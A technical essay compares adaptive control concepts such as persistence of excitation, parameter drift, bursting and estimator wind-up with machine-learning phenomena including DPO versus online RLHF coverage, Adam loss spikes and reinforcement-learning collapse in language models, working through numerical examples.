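An adaptive controller can drive the tracking error to zero without learning the true parameters. In the Lyapunov proof for the unknown gain, the derivative of $V$ was $-ae^2$, which contains the tracking error but not the parameter error. Once the tracking error is zero, $V$ stops falling and any remaining parameter error stays. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) states the general result that both errors stay bounded and, if the regressor is bounded too, the tracking error goes to zero. The theorem does not require excitation, which the paper adds as a condition only to prove that the estimates reach the true values.

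Suppose a controller for the same first-order plant has the estimates $\hat b = 4$ and $\hat c = 2$, both twice the true values. To hold the output at $r$, it calculates the input $u = (\hat c/\hat b)\,r = r/2$. The real plant then settles at exactly $r$, because the true ratio $c/b$ is also $1/2$. The controller could hold one set point after another for years without steady-state error. But if an engineer used its model to produce a sinusoidal output of amplitude 1 at one radian per second, the calculated input would be too small, and the output's amplitude would be only 0.79.

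Annaswamy and Fradkov see this mostly as a strength, because engineers can guarantee safe behaviour before learning is complete. It also means that good performance is not evidence that the parameters are correct. Good tracking under a constant command shows only that the estimated ratio is right. To learn more, an engineer has to vary the command.

### What a fixed set of comparisons can teach

A similar question arises in RLHF when developers collect comparisons only once, because the new policy may produce answers quite unlike those in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) works out how much coverage two families of methods need.

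The first family is online RLHF, where "online" means that the policy trains on new answers it writes itself. The reward model scores these answers, and people make no new judgements. The second family is offline contrastive methods, which train the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

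DPO relies on a formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. For a reward $r$ it is

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving the formula for the reward gives every policy an implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. DPO substitutes this reward into the preference formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It doesn't need a separate reward model or new answers from the policy.

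Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the compared answers. *Global coverage* then requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; C_{\mathrm{glo}} .$$

*Local coverage* requires such a bound only for policies within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the reference model. Its constant $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and may be much smaller.

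Global coverage is an extreme requirement. It must hold for every policy, including those that always give the same answer, so the reference model must give each possible answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. In one of the paper's experiments, summaries could be up to 53 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ sequences of that length, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least that large.

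### Why DPO needs global coverage

The counterexample has one prompt and three possible answers. The reference model writes the first two with probability 1/2 each and never writes the third. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the best policy under people's preferences is $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. The policy $(0.54, 0.36, 0.10)$ fits the comparisons equally well because its first two probabilities have the same ratio, yet it gives probability 0.10 to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

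The policy $(0.06, 0.04, 0.90)$ fits equally well. Lowering the first two probabilities by a common factor doesn't change the fit, just as multiplying $b$ and $c$ by a common factor didn't change it under a constant input. Song and colleagues strengthen the result by assuming that the implied reward is nearly correct, in absolute terms, on the answers the reference model writes. This assumption rules out the second policy but not the first, which misses the right implied rewards by only about 0.1. But the first policy's KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never writes the third answer, so the policy's value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the KL penalty would be very large instead of infinite.

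If global coverage holds and the average squared reward error on the reference model's answers is $\epsilon$, DPO is guaranteed to produce a policy that falls short of the optimum by at most order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The factor $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ arises because the new policy may give an answer up to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as often as the reference model did, which magnifies the effect of any error on that answer. With a constant of $10^{249}$, the guarantee is useless in practice.

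### Why online RLHF can do with less

Online RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that the learned reward is bounded. For every reward model that training could produce, the score must lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference model is itself a candidate policy, and it pays no KL penalty. A policy that beats it must gain at least as much reward as it pays in penalty, and the gain can't exceed $2R'$. Hence

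$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The trained policy therefore stays within a known distance of the reference model, and coverage matters only within that distance. The shortfall is at most of order $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\epsilon}$, with $\varepsilon = 2R'/\beta$. In the example with three answers, the trained policy gives the third answer zero probability.

Without the bound, online RLHF also fails on the same three answers, because the reward model's score for the third answer can grow without limit and the policy can end up giving only that answer. Song and colleagues consider the bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise the scores, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural limit. They also show that DPO gets the same guarantee if it discards every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$, which addresses the concern that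 assuming a bound only for online RLHF makes the comparison a little unfair. The advantage of online RLHF thus comes from limiting how far the policy moves, and a separate reward model is only one way to do that.

They tested a practical version of this repair, which adds a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on answers the policy generates during training. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose from 44 to 50.5 per cent. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 42 to 46 per cent, but results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. The experiments support the explanation, but they did not measure coverage itself.

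Local coverage can still be poor when the penalty is weak. The policy that exactly maximises the objective can make an answer up to $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $R' = 1$, this factor is about 55 at $\beta = 0.5$ but nearly 500 million at $\beta = 0.1$, where the guarantee is still finite but of little use.

### When good performance implies good coverage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, found a connection between a policy's coverage and its value. They replace the worst-case ratio with an average one. The coverage of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by a policy $\pi$ is the expected value of $\pi^*/\pi$ over the answers that $\pi^*$ writes, and it equals 1 if the two are identical. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and no policy departs too far from the reference model, then

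$$\mathrm{Cov} \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\,\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta},$$

where $J$ is the value of a policy under the RLHF objective with the true human reward, and $\kappa$ is a constant of order $e^{2R/\beta}$. A policy that is nearly optimal must therefore write the optimal policy's answers reasonably often.

Good performance tells us more here than it did in tracking because of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, two policies that each always give a single, different answer can be almost equally good, even though neither covers the other. The penalty spreads the optimal policy over many answers, so a policy that leaves some of them out loses value. Huang and colleagues use this result to choose between several imperfect reward models. They pick the one that leads to the most valuable policy, which is also a good source of new data.

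The result gives developers limited reassurance. $J$ contains the true human reward, so a high score from the reward model proves nothing about coverage. The bound also grows quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, a policy whose value is 0.1 below the optimum has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is about 50 million, even for a gap of only 0.01.

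Fixed data impose a similar limit throughout reinforcement learning. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results from 2018 to 2025 and finds that the number of samples needed usually has coverage as a factor. If the coverage coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions. Steier advises developers to estimate coverage before they deploy a policy and to hold off if coverage is poor. Åström similarly advised engineers to stop adapting if the data were uninformative.

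### An eigenvalue and a ratio

Persistence of excitation sets a lower limit on an eigenvalue, and coverage sets an upper limit on a ratio of probabilities. The two conditions can be compared directly if the reward is linear in known features of the answer, $r = \theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. A comparison of two answers then depends on the difference between their features, $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, which acts as the regressor. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the compared pairs. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is positive, unlimited comparisons determine $\theta$. This eigenvalue condition is the excitation condition with an average over data in place of an integral over time.

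Coverage is a different condition even here. Write $\Sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the matrix on the reference model's answers and $\Sigma_\pi$ for the matrix on a later policy's answers. If the ratio of probabilities never exceeds $C$, then for any error $\delta$ in the parameters,

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma_\pi\,\delta \;\le\; C^2\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\delta .$$

An error that did not show up in the old data therefore does not show up in the new answers either. Excitation rules out such errors, while coverage makes them harmless for the policies it applies to. For example, a policy identical to the reference model has perfect coverage ($C = 1$) even if the comparisons leave most of $\theta$ undetermined.

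The reverse can also happen. Song and colleagues give an example in which the features of three answers are $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. The second answer lies halfway between the others, so comparing the first two also shows how the third would rank, although nobody has judged it. Suppose that people prefer the second answer to the first 60 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives each answer a probability of one third, the best policy gives them probabilities of 21, 32 and 47 per cent. The preferred second answer loses probability along with the rejected first. Researchers had been puzzled to see this in DPO training, but in this example it is correct. The result depends entirely on the features being right. Large networks have no short list of known features, and when there are more parameters than comparisons, the data always leave some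 directions in parameter space undetermined.

For linear rewards, then, the excitation condition is a shared theorem, because the same matrix determines whether the parameters can be learned. The coverage results as a whole reflect a shared mechanism, in which the data fit several explanations and the learner performs badly when it acts where those explanations disagree. Coverage is not a rediscovery, because the condition and the usual remedy both differ. A control engineer varies the input until the data separate the explanations, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to answers people have already judged. Collecting new comparisons would be closer to excitation.

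An adaptive controller can track well without excitation because it continually measures and corrects its tracking error. RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons has no such measurement, so it needs coverage even to guarantee good performance.

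## Why can a learning system work for a long time and then suddenly fail?

A learning system can fail suddenly after working well for a long time if something inside it has been changing without affecting its output. In adaptive controllers, the hidden change is usually either *parameter drift*, in which the estimates move slowly in directions that the data do not constrain, or a growing estimator gain. Loss spikes in neural networks trained with the Adam optimiser share part of this mechanism. The collapses that several groups reported in 2026 when training language models with reinforcement learning share less of it.

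### Anderson's example of bursting

Anderson's example uses the first-order plant $dy/dt + cy = bu$ again. The designer wants every deviation from the command $r$ to shrink in proportion to $e^{-dt}$. Engineers call the coefficient of $t$, here $-d$, the *pole* of the closed loop. Deviations die out if the pole is negative and grow if it is positive. Since $b$ and $c$ are unknown, the controller calculates its input from the estimates:

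$$u = \frac{d\,r - (d-\hat c)\,y}{\hat b}.$$

This puts the pole at $-\left(c + b(d-\hat c)/\hat b\right)$, which equals $-d$ if the estimates are right. A constant command again fixes only the ratio, so $\hat c/\hat b$ settles at $c/b$ and the pole simplifies to $-bd/\hat b$, where the data do not determine $\hat b$.

Let $b = c = 1$ and $d = 5$, so that $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ are equal once the ratio is right.

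| Estimate $\hat b$ | Pole | A small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.5 | halves every 0.28 time units |
| 1 (correct) | −5 | halves every 0.14 time units |
| 0.1 | −50 | halves every 0.014 time units |
| −0.1 | +50 | doubles every 0.014 time units |

For every positive estimate $\hat b$, the steady tracking error is zero. The response even gets faster as $\hat b$ approaches zero, because the controller divides by $\hat b$ and so makes stronger corrections. Just below zero, the corrections have the wrong sign. A real plant would become unstable before $\hat b$ reached zero. With the unmodelled dynamics from the Rohrs simulations, the limit is $\hat b \approx 0.14$ by the Routh–Hurwitz criterion.

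Noise can move the estimates towards that limit, much as a small disturbance could push the parameters along a line in the Rohrs simulations. The noise slightly perturbs the regressor $(u, -y)$, so each correction has a small component along the line $\hat b = \hat c$, and these components can add up.

Suppose the estimates have reached $\hat b = \hat c = -0.1$ and the output is off by a small amount $\delta$. Under the model, the deviation shrinks at the rate $5\delta$, but in the real plant it grows at the rate $50\delta$. While $\delta$ is zero, the model and the plant agree, so the estimates don't change. Once there is a deviation of 0.001, it grows to 1 in about 0.14 time units, and by then the prediction error is 55.

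The burst also supplies the missing information. Under the constant command, the regressor pointed only in the direction $(1, -1)$. As the output runs away, the input changes 51 times as much as the output, so the regressor points in new directions. The estimator can then correct $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ separately, which makes the loop stable again. Once the signals settle, the regressor returns to its old direction and the drift can resume.

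### Bursts under weak excitation

Anderson described this bursting behaviour in 1985 and attributed it to commands that are not persistently exciting. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, showed that bursts can continue even with a persistently exciting command if it is too weak compared with the disturbance.

Their plant is $y_{t+1} = a y_t + u_t + w$, with an unknown coefficient $a$ and a constant disturbance $w$. The controller applies $u_t = r - \hat\theta_t y_t$, where $\hat\theta$ is its estimate of $a$. With the parameter error $\tilde\theta = \hat\theta - a$, the loop becomes

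$$y_{t+1} = -\tilde\theta_t\, y_t + r + w .$$

Since there is only one unknown, any constant nonzero command is persistently exciting, and without a disturbance the estimate converges to $a$. With a disturbance, adaptation stops when the output equals $r$, which requires $\tilde\theta = w/r$. The error in the estimate then cancels the disturbance. At this value, each step multiplies a small deviation by $-w/r$. If the disturbance is half the size of the command, the factor is −0.5 and the loop is stable. If it is twice the size of the command, the factor is −2, and the loop is unstable at the parameter value that would give perfect tracking.

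España and Praly therefore expect the loop to settle if the command is larger than the disturbance. If the command is smaller and has the same sign, bursts may occur at first and then give way to a steady oscillation. If it is smaller and has the opposite sign, the bursts can continue indefinitely.

The hardest case is holding the output at zero, which is also a regulator's most ordinary task. With $r = 0$ and a slow drift, their adaptation rule increases $\tilde\theta$ by about $w^2/(1+\tilde\theta)^2$ per step. For $w^2 = 0.005$, the value in their simulations, the parameter takes about 470 steps to move from its correct value to the stability limit at $\tilde\theta = 1$. This time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance $w$, the same square law that Rohrs and colleagues found. The burst is brief. Once the output reaches 1, about 14 times the disturbance, a single update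 roughly halves the parameter error and makes the loop stable again.

A better estimator would not remove the problem. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves this for any estimator that finds the true parameters when the data are informative and free of disturbances. Suppose a plant $y = \theta\phi$ has $\theta = 1$, an input $\phi$ of 0.001, and a disturbance of 0.01. The measurements are exactly those of an undisturbed plant with $\theta = 11$, so a good estimator converges to 11. If the input then rises to 1, the prediction is wrong by about 10. That error stays at about 10 even if the disturbance and the first input are both ten times smaller. The size of the worst burst therefore depends on how wide a range of parameters the engineer considers plausible and how large the input can become, and hardly at all on the size of the disturbance.

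### Estimator wind-up

The gain of an estimator can also change unnoticed. Ordinary recursive least squares, the method that estimated the truck's mass, gives every measurement equal weight, so new data eventually have almost no effect. To follow a plant that changes, engineers usually discount old data by a forgetting factor $\rho$ slightly below 1. The algorithm keeps an *information matrix* $R$ and calculates its gain from it:

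$$R_k = \rho R_{k-1} + \phi_k\phi_k^{\top}, \qquad L_k = R_k^{-1}\phi_k .$$

If the regressor is zero, nothing replaces the information that the algorithm discards. After $k$ such steps, $R$ shrinks to $\rho^k R_0$ and its inverse grows by a factor of $\rho^{-k}$. With $\rho = 0.99$, a thousand such steps multiply the inverse by about 23,000. If the regressor is nonzero but always points the same way, the inverse grows only in the other directions.

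While the data remain uninformative, the larger gain has no effect, because it multiplies a regressor that has no component in those directions. Once a regressor does have such a component, the gain amplifies the measurement's noise. Suppose there is one parameter, $R_0 = 1$, and a measurement arrives with a regressor of 0.1 and a noise of 1. Before the quiet period, the noise would have moved the estimate by about 0.1. After a thousand quiet steps, it moves the estimate by about 10, because the estimator has discarded its old evidence and fits the parameter to this one noisy measurement.

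*Exponential Resetting and Cyclic Resetting Recursive Least Squares* (Lai and Bernstein, 2023) simulates this with four parameters and $\rho = 0.9$. For the first 500 steps the regressor was strong and the estimator worked well. For the next 500 the regressor was much weaker but the noise was unchanged. The largest eigenvalue of $R^{-1}$ rose above 100, and the estimates became erratic. Two modified versions, which let $R$ decay towards a chosen positive matrix instead of zero, kept that eigenvalue near 1 and limited the estimation error.

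Wind-up and drift are separate processes. In España and Praly's example, the gain can't wind up because it never exceeds one half, yet the loop still bursts. When both processes occur, they affect the same directions, because data that don't hold a parameter in place also don't replenish the information about it.

### Loss spikes in Adam

A loss spike is a sharp rise in the training loss that usually subsides. Chowdhery and colleagues saw dozens of them in 2022 when they trained PaLM, a large language model. They restarted training about 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. When they later fed the skipped batches to the model, no spike occurred, so the data alone could not have caused the spikes.

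Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, reproduced the spikes in a model with 546 billion parameters. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no spikes. Shortly before a spike, the gradients in the large model's early layers were orders of magnitude smaller than those elsewhere. Most of the spikes subsided within about a dozen steps without intervention. The researchers attributed the spikes to Adam, the optimiser used in all of these runs.

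Adam gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps running averages of the gradient $g$ and of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

These formulas omit a correction that matters only early in training. Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. With the usual setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ has a memory of about a thousand steps. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives larger steps to parameters whose gradients have recently been small.

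Adam therefore has its own version of the $2/\gamma$ limit on the curvature. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the averaging in $m$ raises the limit by a factor of 19, so for a curvature $\lambda$ the steps are stable only if

$$\frac{\gamma\lambda}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon} < 38 .$$

If $v$ shrinks while the curvature and the learning rate stay constant, the left side grows until it passes the limit. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides what follows into five stages.

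1. The loss falls steadily.
2. As the fit improves, the gradients shrink and $v$ decays. The effective learning rate $\gamma/\sqrt{v}$ rises.
3. The effective rate passes the limit, and the gradients begin to grow. Old gradients still dominate $v$, so it keeps falling and the instability gets worse.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise $v$, which lowers the effective rate.
5. The steps are stable again, and the loss resumes its fall. The cycle can then repeat.

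They showed this first on the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, where the curvature is always 1. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.99$ and a learning rate far below gradient descent's limit of 2, Adam crossed its own limit at epoch 782. After that, $\sqrt{v}$ kept falling by about half a per cent per epoch until the gradients raised it at epoch 845, when the effective rate was about 37 per cent above the limit. In a second run with $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ followed the gradients closely, and the effective curvature hovered at the limit without a spike.

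The same sequence occurred in real networks. A transformer with 10 million parameters, trained on synthetic reasoning problems, had seven spikes. Before each one, $v$ for some of its layers shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step, as the formula predicts when new gradients are negligible. The curvature in the direction of the gradient stayed above the limit for three steps in a row at all seven spikes and at no other time. A language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, also had several spikes with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and fewer with lower values.

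The proof covers only the one-dimensional quadratic loss, and the networks tested were far smaller than those in which the problem first appeared. Bai and colleagues note that many recent language models already use a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 or lower, but Molybog's 546-billion-parameter model used 0.95 and still had spikes. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) offer a possible reason in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*. They trained six small models with many combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. A larger $\beta_2$ did bring spikes, but the threshold differed from that for the quadratic loss. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, they estimate that spikes occur above a $\beta_2$ of about 0.987 for the quadratic loss and about 0.73 for a small transformer, so 0.95 is in the stable region for the quadratic loss but well inside the unstable region for the transformer. They trace the difference to the shape of the loss, which is flat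 close to a minimum but steep a short distance away, so a normal step can land on the steep part.

### Small inputs and small errors

Estimator wind-up and Adam's spikes develop similarly. In both cases, the algorithm divides by a measure of recent signals, so its step size grows when those signals become small. The growth goes unnoticed until a disturbance or an instability exposes it. The information matrix $R$ depends only on the regressor, but Adam's $v$ depends on the gradient. For a linear model with squared error, the gradient is the regressor times the error, so $v$ also shrinks when the error does.

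The loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ is the squared error of a linear model whose regressor is always 1, which is as persistently exciting as a single regressor can be. Recursive least squares with $\rho = 0.99$ would settle at $R = 100$ on these data and never wind up. Adam does wind up, but it does so because the fit is improving, so an engineer who checked the data for excitation would find nothing wrong.

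The remedies also differ. Least squares benefits from a longer memory. With $\rho = 0.999$ instead of 0.99, a thousand quiet steps multiply $R^{-1}$ by 2.7 instead of 23,000. Adam benefits from a shorter memory, although a smaller $\beta_2$ also makes $v$ decay faster. The remedies differ because the two methods weight new data differently. Least squares adds $\phi\phi^{\top}$ at full weight, so the first informative measurement restores $R$ whatever the forgetting factor. Adam multiplies the new squared gradient by $1-\beta_2$. To double $v$ in one step, a gradient must be about 32 times $\sqrt{v}$ if $\beta_2$ is 0.999, but only 3.3 times if it is 0.9. With a shorter memory, $v$ can therefore grow before the oscillations become large.

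Limiting the gain is one remedy that does carry over. Lai and Bernstein's positive matrix stops $R$ from reaching zero, and $\varepsilon$ does the same for Adam's denominator. When Bai and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 at the start of a spike in a small network, the spike disappeared. The usual $10^{-8}$ is too small to do this.

Adam's spikes and estimator wind-up thus share a mechanism, the growing gain. The spikes are still not a rediscovery of wind-up, because a different condition starts the growth and changing the memory has the opposite effect. They also have little in common with drift, since on the quadratic loss the parameter stays close to its correct value until the spike and only the step size changes. Adam spikes on any task with shrinking gradients, so this is a finding about neural network training in general.

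### Collapse in reinforcement learning of language models

The recent reports are mostly about training in which a program checks the model's answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards the correct ones. In GRPO, a common method of this kind, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The model may improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its gains.

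Many of the reports attribute the failure to rounding differences. For speed, developers use one program to generate the answers and another to calculate the updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so their results round differently and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this the *training-inference mismatch*.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse. It compares a standard generator with VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the run with the standard generator improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from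 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the run kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534. The average difference between the standard generator's probabilities and the training program's was tiny, but for a few tokens in a smaller model they differed by a factor of up to about 2.7.

The size of the updates matters too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed both. Rounding alone does not explain this, because the learning rate should hardly affect a mismatch caused only by rounding. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the network amplifies small numerical differences. Running both programs in a more precise 16-bit format did not prevent the collapse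 in their experiments, although *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) cites work in which that format helped.

Old data can have a similar effect. Many systems keep generating answers while the model is being updated, so the answers come from a version several updates old. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO's collapse on such data scales with the staleness multiplied by the learning rate. Control theory gives a similar result for a quadratic loss, where gradients that are $\tau$ steps old lower the limit on $\gamma\lambda$ from 2 to $2\sin\!\left(\pi/(4\tau+2)\right)$. For long delays this is roughly $\pi/(2\tau)$, so stability depends on the product of delay and learning rate. The formula does not strictly apply to GRPO, which calculates its gradient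 at the current weights from old answers. But it suggests that this kind of collapse resembles the MIT rule's overcorrection more than bursting.

Some collapses are unrelated to numerical precision. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes models whose tool calls stopped working because they began to confuse the special tokens marking the start and end of a call, although their underlying ability had not deteriorated much. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), every run that penalised long wrong answers collapsed, even with the smallest penalty tested, and so did one of the runs without a penalty.

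### Does collapse resemble bursting?

Bursting involves a slow drift, data too weak to stop it, and a recovery caused by the instability itself. Drift is the easiest of these to find in the reports. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) observed that the mismatch between the two programs kept growing in a 30-billion-parameter model, although both received the same weights at every step. In their analysis, the mismatch adds a small unintended term to the quantity that training maximises. This term consistently pushes the weights towards greater mismatch, whereas random errors would tend to cancel. Correcting for the bias slowed the growth. Clipping is meant to stabilise training by ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much, but stronger clipping made the mismatch grow faster.

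A systematic error drives this kind of persistent push, so it is closer to the drift of $k_y$ in the Rohrs simulations than to Anderson's example. No one has shown that the weights move in directions the data leave unconstrained. Performance also does not always stay good in the meantime. In a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reported in the VeXact paper, the usual measures of how far the policy had moved looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward had already fallen from 0.87 to about 0.40 by then.

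The evidence on weak excitation is mixed. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all the answers in the group are right or all are wrong, since every advantage is then zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in such training, lists this loss of signal separately from sudden late collapse, which it attributes to keeping the learning rate at its peak. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a related test by training on a quarter of their 13,000 problems. The collapse came slightly later, though it should have come sooner if a lack of variety in the problems caused it.

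There is more evidence for weak excitation as a cause of failure when models train on old answers. Developers often correct for the answers' age by weighting each one by how much more likely the current model is to write it. If 99 answers have weight 1 and one has weight 100, the effective sample size is only about four, meaning the batch is about as informative as four equally weighted answers. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that the effective sample size falls before training diverges, so in this case the data do become less informative before the failure.

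The comparison does not hold for recovery. After its first decline, the 1.7-billion-parameter run partly recovered, but its reward dropped again from about step 1,610 and then fell to nearly zero. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* counts a run as collapsed only if its accuracy stays well below its peak for at least 200 steps, whereas most of Adam's spikes in the 546-billion-parameter model ended within a dozen steps.

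The data probably explain the difference. When an adaptive loop becomes unstable, its signals grow and reveal the errors in its parameters. When a language model collapses, its answers become uniformly wrong and reveal less. With 16 answers per problem, as in Dong and colleagues' runs, a model that is right half the time almost always produces a group with both right and wrong answers. If it is right once in a thousand times, only 1.6 per cent of the groups contain a correct answer, and the rest give no training signal. A ruined policy may have kept PPO from recovering in the HalfCheetah test in the same way.

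The resemblance to bursting is therefore only an analogy, even where the mismatch does cause drift. Like PPO's collapse, the mismatch is a problem for training in general, because the reward in these runs comes from checking whether answers are correct.

An early warning is valuable because a collapsed run is unlikely to recover. In the runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, roughly 200 steps before the smaller model collapsed. They proved that the gradient error caused by the mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises this bound ninefold. Their method uses this growth in length to decide when to start halving the learning rate. This kept training stable in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, where the halving began at steps 204 and 160, respectively.

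## Which safeguards against drift has machine learning reinvented?

Most of the safeguards that control engineers developed against drift in the 1980s have close counterparts in machine learning, but few of these counterparts are clear reinventions. Weight decay has the same formula as one of the safeguards, but statisticians had the formula first. The KL penalty, the most important counterpart for alignment, works similarly but fails against some kinds of reward error.

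### Why a bounded disturbance can drive a gain to infinity

In the Rohrs simulations, a persistent disturbance kept pushing a gain in one direction because the adaptive law integrates a product of signals. Annaswamy and Fradkov show where such a disturbance breaks the stability proof. Take a plant with one state, and let $e$ be its distance from the reference model, $d$ the rate at which the reference model settles, and $k$ an adjustable gain with correct value $k^*$. Without disturbances, the function $V = e^2 + (k-k^*)^2/\gamma$ never increases. A disturbance $v$ changes its derivative to

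$$\dot V = -2d\,e^2 + 2\,e\,v .$$

$V$ still falls whenever $|e|$ exceeds $|v|/d$. When the error is smaller than that, $V$ can rise, and its derivative has no term in $k$ that would stop the gain from growing.

Suppose a controller has to hold the plant $dx/dt = u + v$ at zero, where $v$ is a disturbance. It applies the input $u = -\kappa x$ and adjusts the feedback gain $\kappa$ by the adaptive law $d\kappa/dt = \gamma x^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. Under this law $\kappa$ can only rise. If $v$ is constant, $x$ settles near $v/\kappa$, and $\kappa^3$ grows by about $3\gamma v^2$ per unit of time. With $\gamma = v = 1$ and a starting value of 1, $\kappa$ reaches 10 after about 330 time units and 100 after about 330,000. By then the error has shrunk to about 0.01, so an engineer who watched only the output would think the controller was improving. But a real plant has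 unmodelled dynamics and would become unstable once $\kappa$ grew large enough.

### Five corrections to the adaptive law

A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is small:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \begin{cases} -\gamma\,\phi\,e & \text{if } |e| > e_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the threshold $e_0$ is at least $v_{\max}/d$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible disturbance, $V$ falls whenever the rule is active, and the gain stays bounded. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 stops $\kappa$ at 10. The engineer has to know how large disturbances can get, since one ten times larger than expected would push $\kappa$ to 100 before adaptation stopped. Errors below the threshold also remain uncorrected after the disturbance has gone.

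*Projection* keeps the estimate inside a set chosen in advance. The simplest version cancels any update that would take the estimate across the boundary. Gaudio and colleagues give a smooth version that shrinks outward updates gradually as the estimate nears the boundary. Control theorists have used projection to prove that signals stay bounded despite unmodelled dynamics. But it requires a known parameter range, and the estimate still drifts within it. In the example, $\kappa$ would rise to the upper limit and stay there, which is safe only if the real loop is stable at that value.

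Ioannou and Kokotovic's *σ-modification* of 1984 needs neither a known disturbance nor a known range. It adds a leak that pulls the estimate towards zero:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\left(\phi\,e + \sigma\hat\theta\right).$$

The larger the estimate, the stronger the leak, so a bounded disturbance can't push it to infinity. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the gain in the example settles at about 2.2. But the leak also acts when the estimate is right. Suppose that an estimator measures $y = \phi\theta + v$ with a constant regressor and a constant disturbance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

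$$\hat\theta = \frac{\phi^2\theta + \phi v}{\phi^2 + \sigma}.$$

The disturbance can shift the estimate by at most $|v|/(2\sqrt\sigma)$, however weak the regressor. But even without a disturbance, the estimate is too close to zero, and this bias grows as the regressor gets weaker.

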